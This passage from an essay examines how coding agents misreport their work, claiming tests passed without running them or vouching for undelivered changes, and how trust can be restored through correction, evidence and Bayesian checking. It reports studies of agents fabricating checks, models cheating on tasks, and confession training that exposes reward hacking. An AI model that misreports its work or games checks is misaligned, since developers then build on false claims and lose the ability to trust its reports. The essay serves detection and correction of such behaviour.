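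These findings would be consistent with each other if a promise raises trust at first but lowers it after the next failure. An experiment that ended before that failure would then record only the benefit. Rewarding promises in training is risky for the same reason, since a user who rates a session as it ends sees the agent's promise but not whether the agent keeps it.

Compensation doesn't have this weakness, because the recipient gets it immediately. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) tested several messages from a robot that repeatedly broke trust during a shared task. Compensation worked best, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again.

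### Admitting a failure before anyone complains

An agent's later conduct includes how it handles its next failure. *Oops, I Did It Again* tested whether people judge repeated failures differently when the robot shows that it has noticed them. In the experiment, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, in one of three ways:

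- It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece.
- It put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged.
- It failed to close its gripper, then carried on moving as if it held the piece.

The last of these looks much like an agent reporting a test run it never made. After each failure, the robot responded in one of three ways: it carried on in silence; it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix any problems; or it named the exact fault, apologised and corrected it. Each participant saw all three responses, one per failure.

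Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which went smoothly, and 5.69 after the first failure. It did not fall significantly further after later failures. For the misplaced piece and the empty gripper, people trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure than if it stayed silent. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague admission and the exact diagnosis with a repair (p = .49 for the misplaced piece and p = .15 for the gripper).

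Every acknowledgement in the experiment included an apology, so the results can't show whether it is enough for an agent to admit that something may be wrong. Participants could also see the puzzle, so they could find the misplaced piece from a vague warning, but a developer who reads "something might have gone wrong with the tests" has far more places to look.

When the robot did not react to its failure, it could confuse people as well as lose their trust. One participant felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not." Misplaced pieces could also make people doubt themselves. Another participant said, "it made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong." A developer who believes a false report that her tests pass may likewise look for the fault in her own setup.

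Acknowledging the 15-second freeze made no significant difference. The paper suggests at one point that the acknowledgment reduced trust, but its tests do not support this. Many participants thought the freeze was ordinary processing time, and there was nothing left to fix once it ended.

The experiment also compared people who saw the same failure three times with people who saw three different ones. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but people rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure of a new kind than after a repeat of the first. This difference had disappeared by the third failure. Only 18 people saw the repeated failure, so the evidence is thin. Still, it makes sense that a recurring fault would seem more manageable. If an agent misreports only test runs, the developer can check those and accept the rest. A promise about tests won't help her much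 if the agent next claims to have read a file it never opened.

### Apologies and next moves in a game

In all these experiments, the researchers scripted both the robot's words and its later failures. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an apology or a promise, but not whether an AI that apologises behaves any better afterwards. An agent's follow-through is how well its later actions match what it said after a failure.

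Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, measured follow-through in four language models: Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The outcomes here were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In one of the three versions, they were:

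| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 each | Agent 10, opponent 0 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent 0, opponent 10 | 6 each |

An agent gets a lower penalty in a given round by defecting, whatever its opponent does. But two agents that both defect do worse than two that both cooperate.

The researchers told each agent how the first round had gone without having it play that round. For example, they might say that it had defected while its opponent, a copy of the same model, had cooperated. The agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list. Each agent next saw the other's decision and any message. A separate prompt then asked for its next move, so the researchers could compare its decision about apologising with how it played.

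They repeated this for every outcome, model and version of the penalties, which produced 8,640 game records. In 480 games, the agents knew only the latest outcome. In 7,680, they also received an invented account of the previous round, including who had apologised. In the remaining 480, an apologising agent could take on some of its opponent's penalty as compensation.

The models differed in when they apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral apologised nearly every time it had cooperated while its opponent defected. Claude sometimes apologised after both sides had cooperated.

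The models differed just as much in how often they cooperated after apologising. The table shows the rates for the games without compensation.

| Model | After it alone had defected | After both had defected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% |

Claude was more likely to cooperate on its next move if it had apologised for defecting. When it alone had defected, it cooperated 73% of the time after apologising and 41% when it did not apologise. After mutual defection, the figures were 79% and 51%. Mistral showed the opposite pattern after mutual defection, cooperating in 49% of games when it apologised and 94% when it did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for defecting so consistently that there were almost no cases without an apology for comparison. Overall, which model was playing was a better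 predictor of the next move than whether it had apologised.

Even for Claude, apologising was sometimes associated with less cooperation. After Claude had cooperated and its opponent had defected, Claude cooperated next in 48% of the games where it apologised and 68% of the games where it did not.

Some messages amounted to promises. Gemini wrote that it would choose the cooperative option next round, and did. Claude proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Mistral wrote "Let's cooperate next round" before both sides defected. Ufeoshi and colleagues chose these exchanges as illustrations, so they don't show how often models break promises.

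An agent's stated reason for apologising also predicted later cooperation poorly. When Claude alone had defected and said it was apologising to "repair trust", both sides then cooperated about 74% of the time. When Mistral gave the same reason in the same position, both sides cooperated about 23% of the time.

People tend to assume that someone who pays compensation with an apology means it, but not all the models that paid went on to cooperate reliably. GPT-5.5 offered compensation in 29 of the 30 games where it alone had defected, and both sides cooperated after all 29. Mistral paid in all 30 of its games but then cooperated in only 18. Claude paid in 14, and mutual cooperation followed in 3 of them, compared with 9 of the 16 games where it apologised without paying.

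### Why the apology may not be the cause

Ufeoshi and colleagues warn against reading Claude's figures as evidence that apologising makes it more cooperative, because the agents chose for themselves whether to apologise. Whatever led an agent to apologise in a particular game may also have led it to cooperate.

The invented history is one factor that could affect both apologies and cooperation. After Claude alone had defected, it apologised in about 70% of games if both sides had apologised in the previous round of that history, but in only 23% if Claude alone had. If a friendly history also makes Claude more cooperative, apologies and cooperation will rise together even if apologising has no effect on cooperation.

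Mistral apologised almost every time it had been exploited, but its results show that history can still matter. After it had been exploited, both sides defected next in all 30 games without a history, while both cooperated in 103 of the 480 games with one. Nearly all of those 103 games had a history that showed both sides cooperating.

The apology could still have had some effect, because the prompt for the next move repeated it, and a model may be more likely to cooperate after reading its own offer to do so. To find out, researchers could randomly add apologies to some prompts and remove them from others, then compare the next moves.

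### From the game to a coding session

As in a coding session, an agent in the game says something conciliatory and then acts with its own words still in its context. But keeping the commitment in the game was very easy, since the agent only had to pick one of two options in its next reply. A coding agent that promises to run the tests before reporting on them has to keep that promise after dozens of tool calls, when its context is full of other material. If models sometimes fail to keep their commitments in the game, there is little reason to assume that they will keep them in a long session.

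The game differs greatly from coding work, though. In the game, defecting reduces an agent's own penalty, and an agent that suspects its opponent will defect has a reason to defect too. A coding agent has no such reason to misreport a test run to the developer, and many false reports seem to come from poor checking rather than a choice. The game also ended after one move, so it cannot show whether cooperation lasts. The agents had not really defected, their opponents were copies of themselves, and the penalties were only numbers in a prompt.

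The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often any of these models would repeat a false test report. A researcher could still apply the method to coding agents by recording whether an agent apologises or makes a promise after a false report, then checking its next ten reports against the transcript. Public collections of coding sessions already contain much of the necessary data.

### What remains of a promise in the next session

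Unlike a person, a coding agent that promises to do better may have no record of the promise the next day. The conversation does not change the model's parameters, and a new session normally starts with the vendor's instructions, any saved notes and the developer's request. The agent will have a record of the promise only if one of these includes it.

The promise can disappear during a long session if the program summarises the session and the summary leaves it out. Subagents start with their own contexts and may never receive the promise. If the vendor releases a new model overnight, whether the promise is kept will depend on a different model.

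A promise lasts only if someone writes it down where the next session will load it. Many coding tools load an instruction file from the project's folder at the start of each session, and some let the agent keep its own notes. The developer can add the rule to this file or ask the agent to do it. She should then open the file to check, because the agent's "I've saved this rule for future sessions" can be as false as its "all tests pass". A rule in one project's file usually won't apply to her other projects.

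A stored instruction only adds text to the agent's context. This makes the promised conduct more likely, but the model can still fail to follow the instruction. Breaking an explicit instruction was the most common problem in Tang and colleagues' episodes, but something had gone wrong in every episode, so this doesn't show how often agents disobey. OverclaimBench is more relevant because its agents were instructed to report how they had scoped the work, yet often claimed full reviews they had not done.

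The game adds some indirect evidence that models differ widely in how much they respond to the same stored information. Knowing who had apologised in the previous round improved predictions of Claude's apologies a good deal but did not improve predictions of Gemini's. A saved note that changes one agent's reports might therefore have little effect on another's. None of these studies tested a rule that an agent had saved after its own false report, so how much such a rule helps is unknown.

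The wording of the rule probably matters as well. "Never say tests passed unless you ran them" relies on the judgement of the agent that got it wrong last time. If the rule is instead "End every report with the test command and the last ten lines of its output", the developer can see when these are missing. Where the tool allows it, she can also have a program run the tests whenever the agent finishes, so that running them doesn't depend on the agent following a rule. Replit's plan to separate development databases from live ones uses the same principle.

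An agent can still make an honest commitment by promising only what it can deliver. If it says "I won't do this again", it claims control over sessions it will know nothing about. It could instead say "I've added a rule about test output to the project's instruction file, and later sessions should read it but may not always follow it." This is less comforting, but the developer can immediately confirm that the rule was added and knows not to count on later sessions following it.

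## Recovery by correcting the work and showing the evidence

A promise about future reports does nothing about the false one the developer already has. Recovery means correcting that claim and its consequences, then changing something so that a repeat is less likely. An observer can check whether an agent has taken each of these steps:

1. Withdraw the exact claim.
2. Say what is known and what is not.
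3. Look for other claims made the same way.
4. Repair anything that relied on the false claims.
5. Show evidence that the developer can reproduce.
6. Change the process that let the claim through.

Nobody appears to have tested the six steps together, and the reasons for most of them are practical. They cover the facts, redress and reform in Smith's criteria but not regret, so an apology is optional.

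Naming the exact claim matters because a developer who reads "sorry for the confusion about the tests" still has to work out which sentence was false. She may already have pasted that sentence into a release note or repeated it to a colleague.

Withdrawing a claim doesn't show that its opposite is true. If the agent never ran the tests, they may still pass, so the accurate correction is that the result is unknown. Agents can also withdraw too much. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but missed one, a button on a chart. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had done. Yang and colleagues propose that a correction name the claim it revises, keep the work that the records support, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. They have not tested this on developers.

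The agent should look for other unfaithful claims because most of the reports in which Yang and colleagues found one contained more. An agent that reported running a test because its plan included one could have reported reading a file for the same reason, so the search should cover more than tests.

A false claim may also have spread by the time anyone notices it. In Transluce's case of the invented planning decisions, admitting the fabrication in the chat would not have changed the file of decisions.

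The evidence has to come from outside the agent's own account. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running tests or querying the finished service as checking the work, but not a statement that something "looks correct", and it counts a narrow check only for the property it tests. The check must also come after the work is finished. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, four of the six false reports on newly built agents said that code worked or had passed a check when that code, or the part in question, had never run in its final form. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run.

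The last step is included because an agent working under the same conditions will probably make the same kind of claim again. A stored instruction is a weak version of this step, and a program that runs the tests automatically is a stronger one.

### A pull request that had not changed

In r6748, one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a correction went wrong before it went right. An agent had to deliver merged changes to an existing pull request. The pull request came from a fork, a contributor's own copy of a repository, and tracked a branch there. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request was unchanged.

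The developer questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent looked up which branch the pull request tracked and pushed again, this time to a branch with the expected name, but nothing changed. It then found that it had been pushing to the main repository instead of the fork. It connected to the fork, fetched the current state of the branch and pushed the merge there. Finally, it checked the pull request itself, which now pointed to the right commit and had no conflicts.

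"Done" was an overstatement rather than an invention, since the merge was real and the tests passed. An accurate correction would have kept both facts and withdrawn only the claim that the code had been delivered. The tests could not have exposed the error because they did not check where the code had gone.

The first fix failed because the agent corrected the branch's name without checking that it had the right repository. If it had reported "Fixed" after that push, the developer would have received a second false report about the same work. The final check worked because it examined what the claim was about, and the developer could repeat it by opening the pull request in her browser.

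This was still a partial recovery by the six steps. Yang and colleagues don't mention the agent checking whether it had sent other work to the wrong place, or recording for later sessions that this pull request was in a fork.

### Two replies to one false report

Suppose an agent changes how an invoicing program rounds its totals and reports "All 148 tests pass." The developer looks at the transcript, finds no test run, and tells the agent so. A performative reply might read:

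> You're right, and I'm sorry. It was unacceptable to tell you the tests passed when I hadn't verified them. You rely on me, and I let you down. I take full responsibility, and I will always double-check my work from now on. Everything should be in good shape now, and we can continue whenever you'd like.

A recovery might read:

> I told you that all 148 tests pass, which was false. I hadn't run them after changing the rounding. I have now run them, and 145 pass and 3 fail. The failures are all in the refund tests, because refunds still use the old rounding. I don't know whether any real refunds are wrong, since I can't see live data. I checked my other reports from today against the log and found that I had also said the export page "works with the new totals" without opening it, so that is untested. I removed "fully tested" from the release notes. I haven't touched the refund code, because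 you may want refunds to match the original invoice. You can repeat the test run by checking out commit 4e1c9a and running "make test". I've also added a script that runs the tests whenever I finish and puts the output in my report. It's in its own commit, so you can drop it.

| Step | Performative reply | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the exact claim | Partly: admits the result was unverified, but not that the tests never ran | Yes |
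| Say what is known and what is not | No | Yes: three failures, effect on real refunds unknown |
| Look for similar claims | No | Yes: finds the claim about the export page |
| Repair what relied on them | No | Partly: corrects the release notes, leaves refunds to the developer |
| Show reproducible evidence | No | Yes: names the commit and the command |
| Change the process | No: makes a promise | Yes, though nobody has yet seen the script work |

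The performative reply also includes a new unsupported claim, that everything "should be in good shape now". A developer who believes it will merge code with three failing tests.

Every line of the second reply could still be false, since an agent that invented one test result can invent another, but the developer would find out as soon as she ran the command.

### Whether action restores trust

Between people, amends seem to work better than words alone. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (2002), William Bottom and colleagues studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation had broken down. Apologies and simple explanations helped restore cooperation, but substantive amends helped significantly more. In 2011, Kurt Dirks, Peter Kim and colleagues found that penance repaired trust to the extent that people took it as a sign of repentance. This may not carry over to a coding agent, because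 it is doubtful that an agent can repent. However, compensation was also the most effective response in the earlier experiment with a robot that repeatedly broke trust.

Robots can regain people's confidence by succeeding, without saying anything. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 326 people $10 each and had them bet $2 at a time on either a robot arm or a coin toss. The robot had to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Some participants watched a video in which it failed, some watched it fail and then succeed, and some watched it succeed straight away. The researchers combined each bet and the participant's confidence in it into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

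An uncorrected failure lowered the score by an average of 1.64 points. The score rose by an average of 1.12 points in the groups that saw the robot succeed, whether or not it had failed first. These groups did not differ significantly, even though the robot never apologised or explained.

Everyone then watched two more successes. Participants who had seen an uncorrected failure finished at 3.88, compared with 4.58 for the rest. This gap may exaggerate the lasting harm, because the other participants had seen one more success.

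In one failure that was harder to notice, the robot threw away a reusable thermos and left the bottle on the table. Among the participants who saw this, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, and the average score did not fall. Doing the wrong task smoothly can evidently look like success, much as 225 passing tests can make an undelivered change look finished. Participants could see all of these failures of ability on video, and the robot made no claims about its work, so the study provides little evidence about how people recover from being told something false.

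In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied robots that could not do what someone had asked and tried something else. Their 162 online participants read about household scenes. In one, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but another household member has told it to keep the counter clear, so it uses the table. People trusted the robot more when it attempted a repair and explained it than when it did nothing, and many welcomed even a partial repair. But every repair came with some explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the repair from that of the explanation. Participants called the robot's action appropriate in 47.5% of responses when it only named the type of problem, and in 76.5% when it explained the problem and its choice.

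Some repairs were unwelcome. A robot that could not walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants judged this inappropriate because the dogs might escape or a stranger might get in. Another robot could not go outside to pick flowers for the dining room, so it took them from the living room vase. About half of the participants objected, some because they would have to refill that vase. A coding agent does something similar if it fixes a failing test by removing a feature that another page needs.

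Whether an agent should ask before repairing its error probably depends on the risk. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission. But in a follow-up by Lee and colleagues, five of the eight people who considered dangerous situations did not want the robot to attempt repairs by itself. A coding agent can reasonably rerun tests or correct a false sentence in the release notes without asking, but it should ask before restoring a database or rewriting a shared branch.

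Correcting a mistake may not fully restore trust. In *Repairing Human Trust by Promptly Correcting Robot Mistakes* (2021), participants' typical rating rose from distrust or complete distrust to trust in all four situations once the robot stopped making the error. The average rating still ended below the starting level the researchers had set.

### Telling the developer first

In the pull-request case, recovery began only because the developer checked. An agent that reports its own error keeps her from building on it, and she might never have found the error herself. The tangram experiment suggests that disclosure also helps trust, at least when people can see the fault. Nobody seems to have tested whether developers respond better to an agent that volunteers a fabrication than to one that admits it when questioned.

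An admission of failure may also be more reliable than a claim of success, as the 21 accurate admissions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark suggest. An agent gains little by inventing a failure, at least when no user is pressing it to confess.

In December 2025, OpenAI introduced confession training to try to make such admissions routine. After the model answers, it is told to write a separate confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn a second one by admitting what it did.

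Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is of all answers, including the good ones, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard coding task passes the tests 10% of the time and cheating passes 50% of the time. Training then favours cheating. A lie in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but a model that cheated can easily show how it did so. If the judge accepts this evidence more than half the time, training favours an honest confession.

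OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. One task asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even when the count was wrong, in effect fabricating a small check. The judge got worse at detecting such failures during training. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

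Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, so an agent that wrongly believes it has updated a pull request will confess to nothing. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions its trainers thought to ask but stay silent about the rest. In their newer training run, admissions became more explicit on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for deliberately poor performance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers without admitting why. Confessions also reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and they help a developer only if her tool shows them to her.

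Other researchers have extended the idea. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then confess them. The models became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, which suggests that training a model to admit small errors can also lead it to admit larger ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the model does its main work. Training the adapter therefore can't make the model worse at coding, whereas OpenAI's method trains the same weights for both jobs.

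### Evidence attached to each claim

Showing the basis for each claim in a report can also make errors easier to find. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming to have finished a task state which version of the code it means, the conditions it tested, the record that supports the claim, and anything it has not verified. One agent in their study ran a code checker, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. If the agent had included that line in its report, a careful reader might have noticed that it showed only that the check had finished, not that the check had found no errors.

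*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) describes a system in which an agent can report a task as complete only if it supplies a claim and the evidence for it, and a verifier approves them. The verifier can refuse the claim but cannot edit the work, because it would then end up approving its own repairs.

Linking a claim to evidence helps only if the evidence supports that claim. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after pushing a fix. The health check was real, but its result was for an older version, and the new one had not yet started. A developer who saw a green tick beside the claim might have trusted it more than a claim with no evidence. The agent's report should therefore show the version it checked next to the version it describes.

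### Required checks

Agents rarely test each change as they go. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a recognisable check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited files. The researchers compared 17 methods of getting agents to check their work, using seven models and roughly 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks. For each type of method, the table shows the range of average changes in the percentage of tasks solved.

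| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Self-check before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Telling an agent to run and check its work when it tried to finish did little, with average changes of +2.6 and −0.5 points in one version and +4.5 and +1.5 in another. Refusing to let it finish worked better but cost about 50% to 75% more than normal. The separate reviewer cost at most 25% more, including the repairs that followed.

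The examples suggest why self-checks help less than expected. One agent confirmed that a document compiled but missed its own forbidden word substitutions. Another tested a website by publishing dummy content, left it there, and failed a task that it had passed without the extra check. The separate reviewer could run its own tests but not change the work. In one case it tried a log entry with the date before the internet address, which the agent's own tests had missed. This exposed a fault, and the agent then fixed it.

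Zhang and colleagues measured whether the work was correct but did not measure whether the reports were honest. Requiring a test run should still make fabricated test results less common. If the program around the model runs the tests and inserts the output into the report, the agent has no reason to make up results, though it can still exaggerate what they mean.

### The burden of a long correction

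The recovery reply about the invoices is more than twice as long as the performative one, and a developer who delegated the work to save time may not want to read it. People who judged chatbot apologies often complained about unnecessary information. If the assistant wrote three paragraphs about every small mistake, developers would soon skim them and miss the one about refunds.

Reports can improve without getting longer. Xu and colleagues gave a model the full record of agents' work and had it rewrite their reports at about the same total length. Readers then answered 75.5% of questions about the work correctly, up from 67.2%. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of facts that agents usually leave out brought no detectable further gain. The readers were also models, which don't lose interest as people can, and an agent writing its own report might not do as well.

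Some facts take space to report. When Xu and colleagues added a structured summary of about 3,200 characters to the original reports, readers recovered 28% of the facts they could not otherwise have inferred. With a summary of about 5,700 characters, designed to cover what the reports usually omitted, they recovered 60%. An agent can limit how much the developer has to read by opening with the false claim and any decision the developer has to make, and linking to the logs. It can also match the length to the stakes, using one sentence for a wrong count of to-do items and perhaps a page for a false claim about a live payment system.

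Penalizing reports only for false statements would let an agent score well by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should score well as a report.

The more serious objection is that a correction can be as false as the claim it replaces. The failed second push shows how easily this happens, and a longer correction contains more claims to get wrong. FaithDetector or a similar tool could check the correction before the developer sees it, but the checker needs some independence from the agent. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from showing their reviewer the agent's full history. In *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, the final checker sees only the original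 task and the state of the machine, so the agent's plan and claims can't influence it. It must find the file or program that the task named, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a separate file the agent made.

A reviewing model can be wrong too, and so can a third model that checks the second. The developer can avoid relying on any model's report by running one command herself, or by reading output that came straight from the test program. She should also check whether the agent changed the tests, since a suite will pass if the agent has deleted the tests that failed.

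## How much trust should return

After an agent corrects a false report, the developer still has to decide how far to believe the next one. A successful repair leaves her with an appropriate level of trust, which may differ from the level she had before. Lee and See give designers this aim in *Trust in automation* (2004): "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Their review includes examples of harm from both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and missed their potential benefits.

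If trust should match reliability, a repair that raises trust without raising reliability can do harm. Suppose 80% of an agent's claims about its tests are true, but the developer believes 95% are. She catches a fabrication and lowers her estimate to 80%, but a moving apology brings it back to 95%. She will now accept more false claims than if the agent had not apologized, and some of the harm will fall on the people who use her software.

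Trust is fairly easy to raise without improving reliability. Lee and See cite research in which a formal photograph of the author made an article seem more trustworthy, and in which pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it included detailed pictures. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, announcing a model update that never happened raised trust more than any other message.

An apology might help a developer who has lost too much trust after an error, but it would also raise the trust of one who has lost too little. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), research on automation counts trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Trust caused by an apology does not meet this standard, even if it ends up at the right level, because the apology would have worked equally well for a worse agent. Evidence that the agent's reports are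 accurate can also correct an excessive loss of trust, and an unreliable agent would find it harder to supply.

Vendors may still prefer the apology, since they benefit when developers use their tools more. Baltes and colleagues point out that some of the papers that equate trust with accepting generated code have co-authors from companies with a commercial interest in adoption.

### A running count

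A simple model shows how much evidence a developer needs before her trust should return. Suppose she checks some of the agent's claims and records whether each was true. At the start she knows nothing about the agent, so she treats every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Her best estimate of the agent's reliability is then

expected reliability = (true claims + 1) ÷ (checked claims + 2).

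| Checked claims so far | Expected reliability | Chance that the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 = 50% | 50% |
| 20 true | 21/22 = 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 20 true, 1 fabricated | 21/23 = 91.3% | 8.7% |
| 41 true, 1 fabricated | 42/44 = 95.5% | 4.5% |

The fabrication lowers the estimate by only about four percentage points, but the agent needs 21 more checked true claims to restore it, one more than it had before the fabrication. The formula in effect starts with one imaginary failure and the fabrication adds a second, so the total has to double before the proportion of failures is the same again.

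Claims the developer hasn't checked should not change her estimate. If the agent makes 200 more claims and she checks none of them, her estimate should still be 91.3%, though she will probably feel more confident than that after a month without obvious trouble.

### When a check is worth the time

Whether four percentage points matter depends on what the developer would do differently. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and always finds a false claim, while a false claim that she misses costs her 100 minutes later. Checking pays when

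chance of a false claim × 100 minutes > 5 minutes,

that is, when the chance is above 5%. After 20 true claims it is 4.5%, so skipping the check costs 4.5 minutes on average and she does slightly better to skip it. After the fabrication it is 8.7%, and she should check. A single fabrication has changed the decision even though she still expects more than nine claims in ten to be true.

The chance falls back to 5% after she checks 17 more claims and finds them all true. Those checks take 85 minutes and, based on her estimate at each check, avoid an expected loss of about 113 minutes, so a period of distrust is worthwhile here, but not by much.

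A user should check a claim if the probability that it is false exceeds the time a check takes divided by the time a missed falsehood would waste. Suppose a check takes five minutes. If a wrong count of to-do items would waste 10 minutes, she should check the count only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. If a false claim about a payment system would waste 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks, the threshold is 0.1%. Starting from a uniform prior, she would need to check 998 claims and find them all true before the probability of a false one fell to that level, so in practice she should always check claims about the payment system.

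Faster checks also lower the threshold for checking. If the agent names the exact command and version, and the check then takes one minute, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a false claim is above 1%. The developer should then check both before and after the fabrication, so she doesn't have to decide how much she trusts the agent. This is a strong practical argument for reproducible evidence.

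Each check also improves her estimate for later claims. The model leaves out this benefit, so some checks are worth making even below the threshold.

### One fabrication as evidence of a habit

A fabricated "I ran it" may show that the agent writes such sentences without checking anything, in which case its other claims are suspect for the same reason. In Yang and colleagues' random sample, most reports with one unfaithful claim had others. The running count does not reflect this, because it includes a fabrication as just one bad result among many.

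To allow for this, suppose there are only two possibilities. A careful agent makes true claims 99% of the time, and a careless one 80% of the time. The developer is 90% sure that hers is careful, so the odds are 9 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after any new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if careful ÷ chance of the evidence if careless).

If 1% of a careful agent's claims are false and 20% of a careless agent's are, one false claim divides the odds that the agent is careful by 20. Odds of 9 to 1 fall to 0.45 to 1, which lowers the probability that the agent is careful from 90% to 31%. Each later claim that is checked and found true multiplies the odds by 99/80, or about 1.24.

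| Evidence | Belief that the agent is careful | Chance that the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 2.9% |
| After one false claim | 31% | 14.1% |
| After 10 more true claims | 79% | 5.0% |
| After 15 more true claims | 92% | 2.6% |

The developer needs 15 checked true claims to regain 90% confidence, since 14 bring her only to 89.9%. If the agent makes a second false claim right after the first, her belief falls to 2% and she needs 29 checked true claims.

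Trust falls further in this model than in the running count, but the developer can stop checking after about 10 true claims instead of 17. This is because an agent that is wrong a fifth of the time would make ten true claims in a row only 11% of the time. A careless agent is harder to rule out if it makes fewer errors. If the careless agent were right 95% of the time, one false claim would leave the developer 64% sure that her agent was careful, but she would need 40 true claims to get back to 90%.

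A habit of fabrication also casts doubt on claims the developer has already accepted. If she accepted 30 claims earlier in the week without checking them, discovering the fabrication should raise the number she expects to be false from about one to about four.

All these percentages are invented, and given how often Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims, 99% may be too high. Both models also hold the agent's reliability constant. If the vendor releases a new AI model, much of the old record, good or bad, no longer applies.

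### Why a routine apology carries no information

By Bayes' rule, an apology is evidence that an agent is careful only if careful agents are more likely to apologise than careless ones. Suppose both kinds apologise every time a developer catches an error. The apology then multiplies the odds by one, and her belief that the agent is careful stays at 31%. Expressing more feeling doesn't help if both kinds of agent do so equally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, for example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, so an apology alone revealed almost nothing about their next move.

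A reply is evidence that an agent is careful only if careful agents are more likely to give it than careless ones. Suppose that, when caught, careful agents find and disclose their other false claims 60% of the time and careless agents do so 20% of the time. A full disclosure then triples the odds that the agent is careful and raises the developer's belief that it is from 31% to 57%, about as much as five checked true claims would. She has to confirm that the disclosure is accurate, and disclosures will lose their value as evidence if training teaches careless agents to produce them as often as careful ones do.

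A change of process is different because it can alter the reliability she is trying to estimate. If a program now runs the tests and puts their output into the report, the agent's past record on test claims is little help in judging new ones. She can start a new count for test claims and keep her existing counts for other claims.

### Following a bad adviser

People can keep trusting an AI too much after it makes errors, especially if nobody points the errors out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In one experiment, with 420 participants, the chatbot argued for the right answer on either all of the first four questions or none. For the fifth, the researchers picked a question that the participant had answered correctly and with great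 confidence, and the chatbot argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the answers followed the bad adviser much less often. Those who did not learn them followed it at least as often as the good one (the difference in the second row was not significant). An unchecked record should not change trust, and here it didn't. As a result, people still relied heavily on a chatbot that had been wrong every time.

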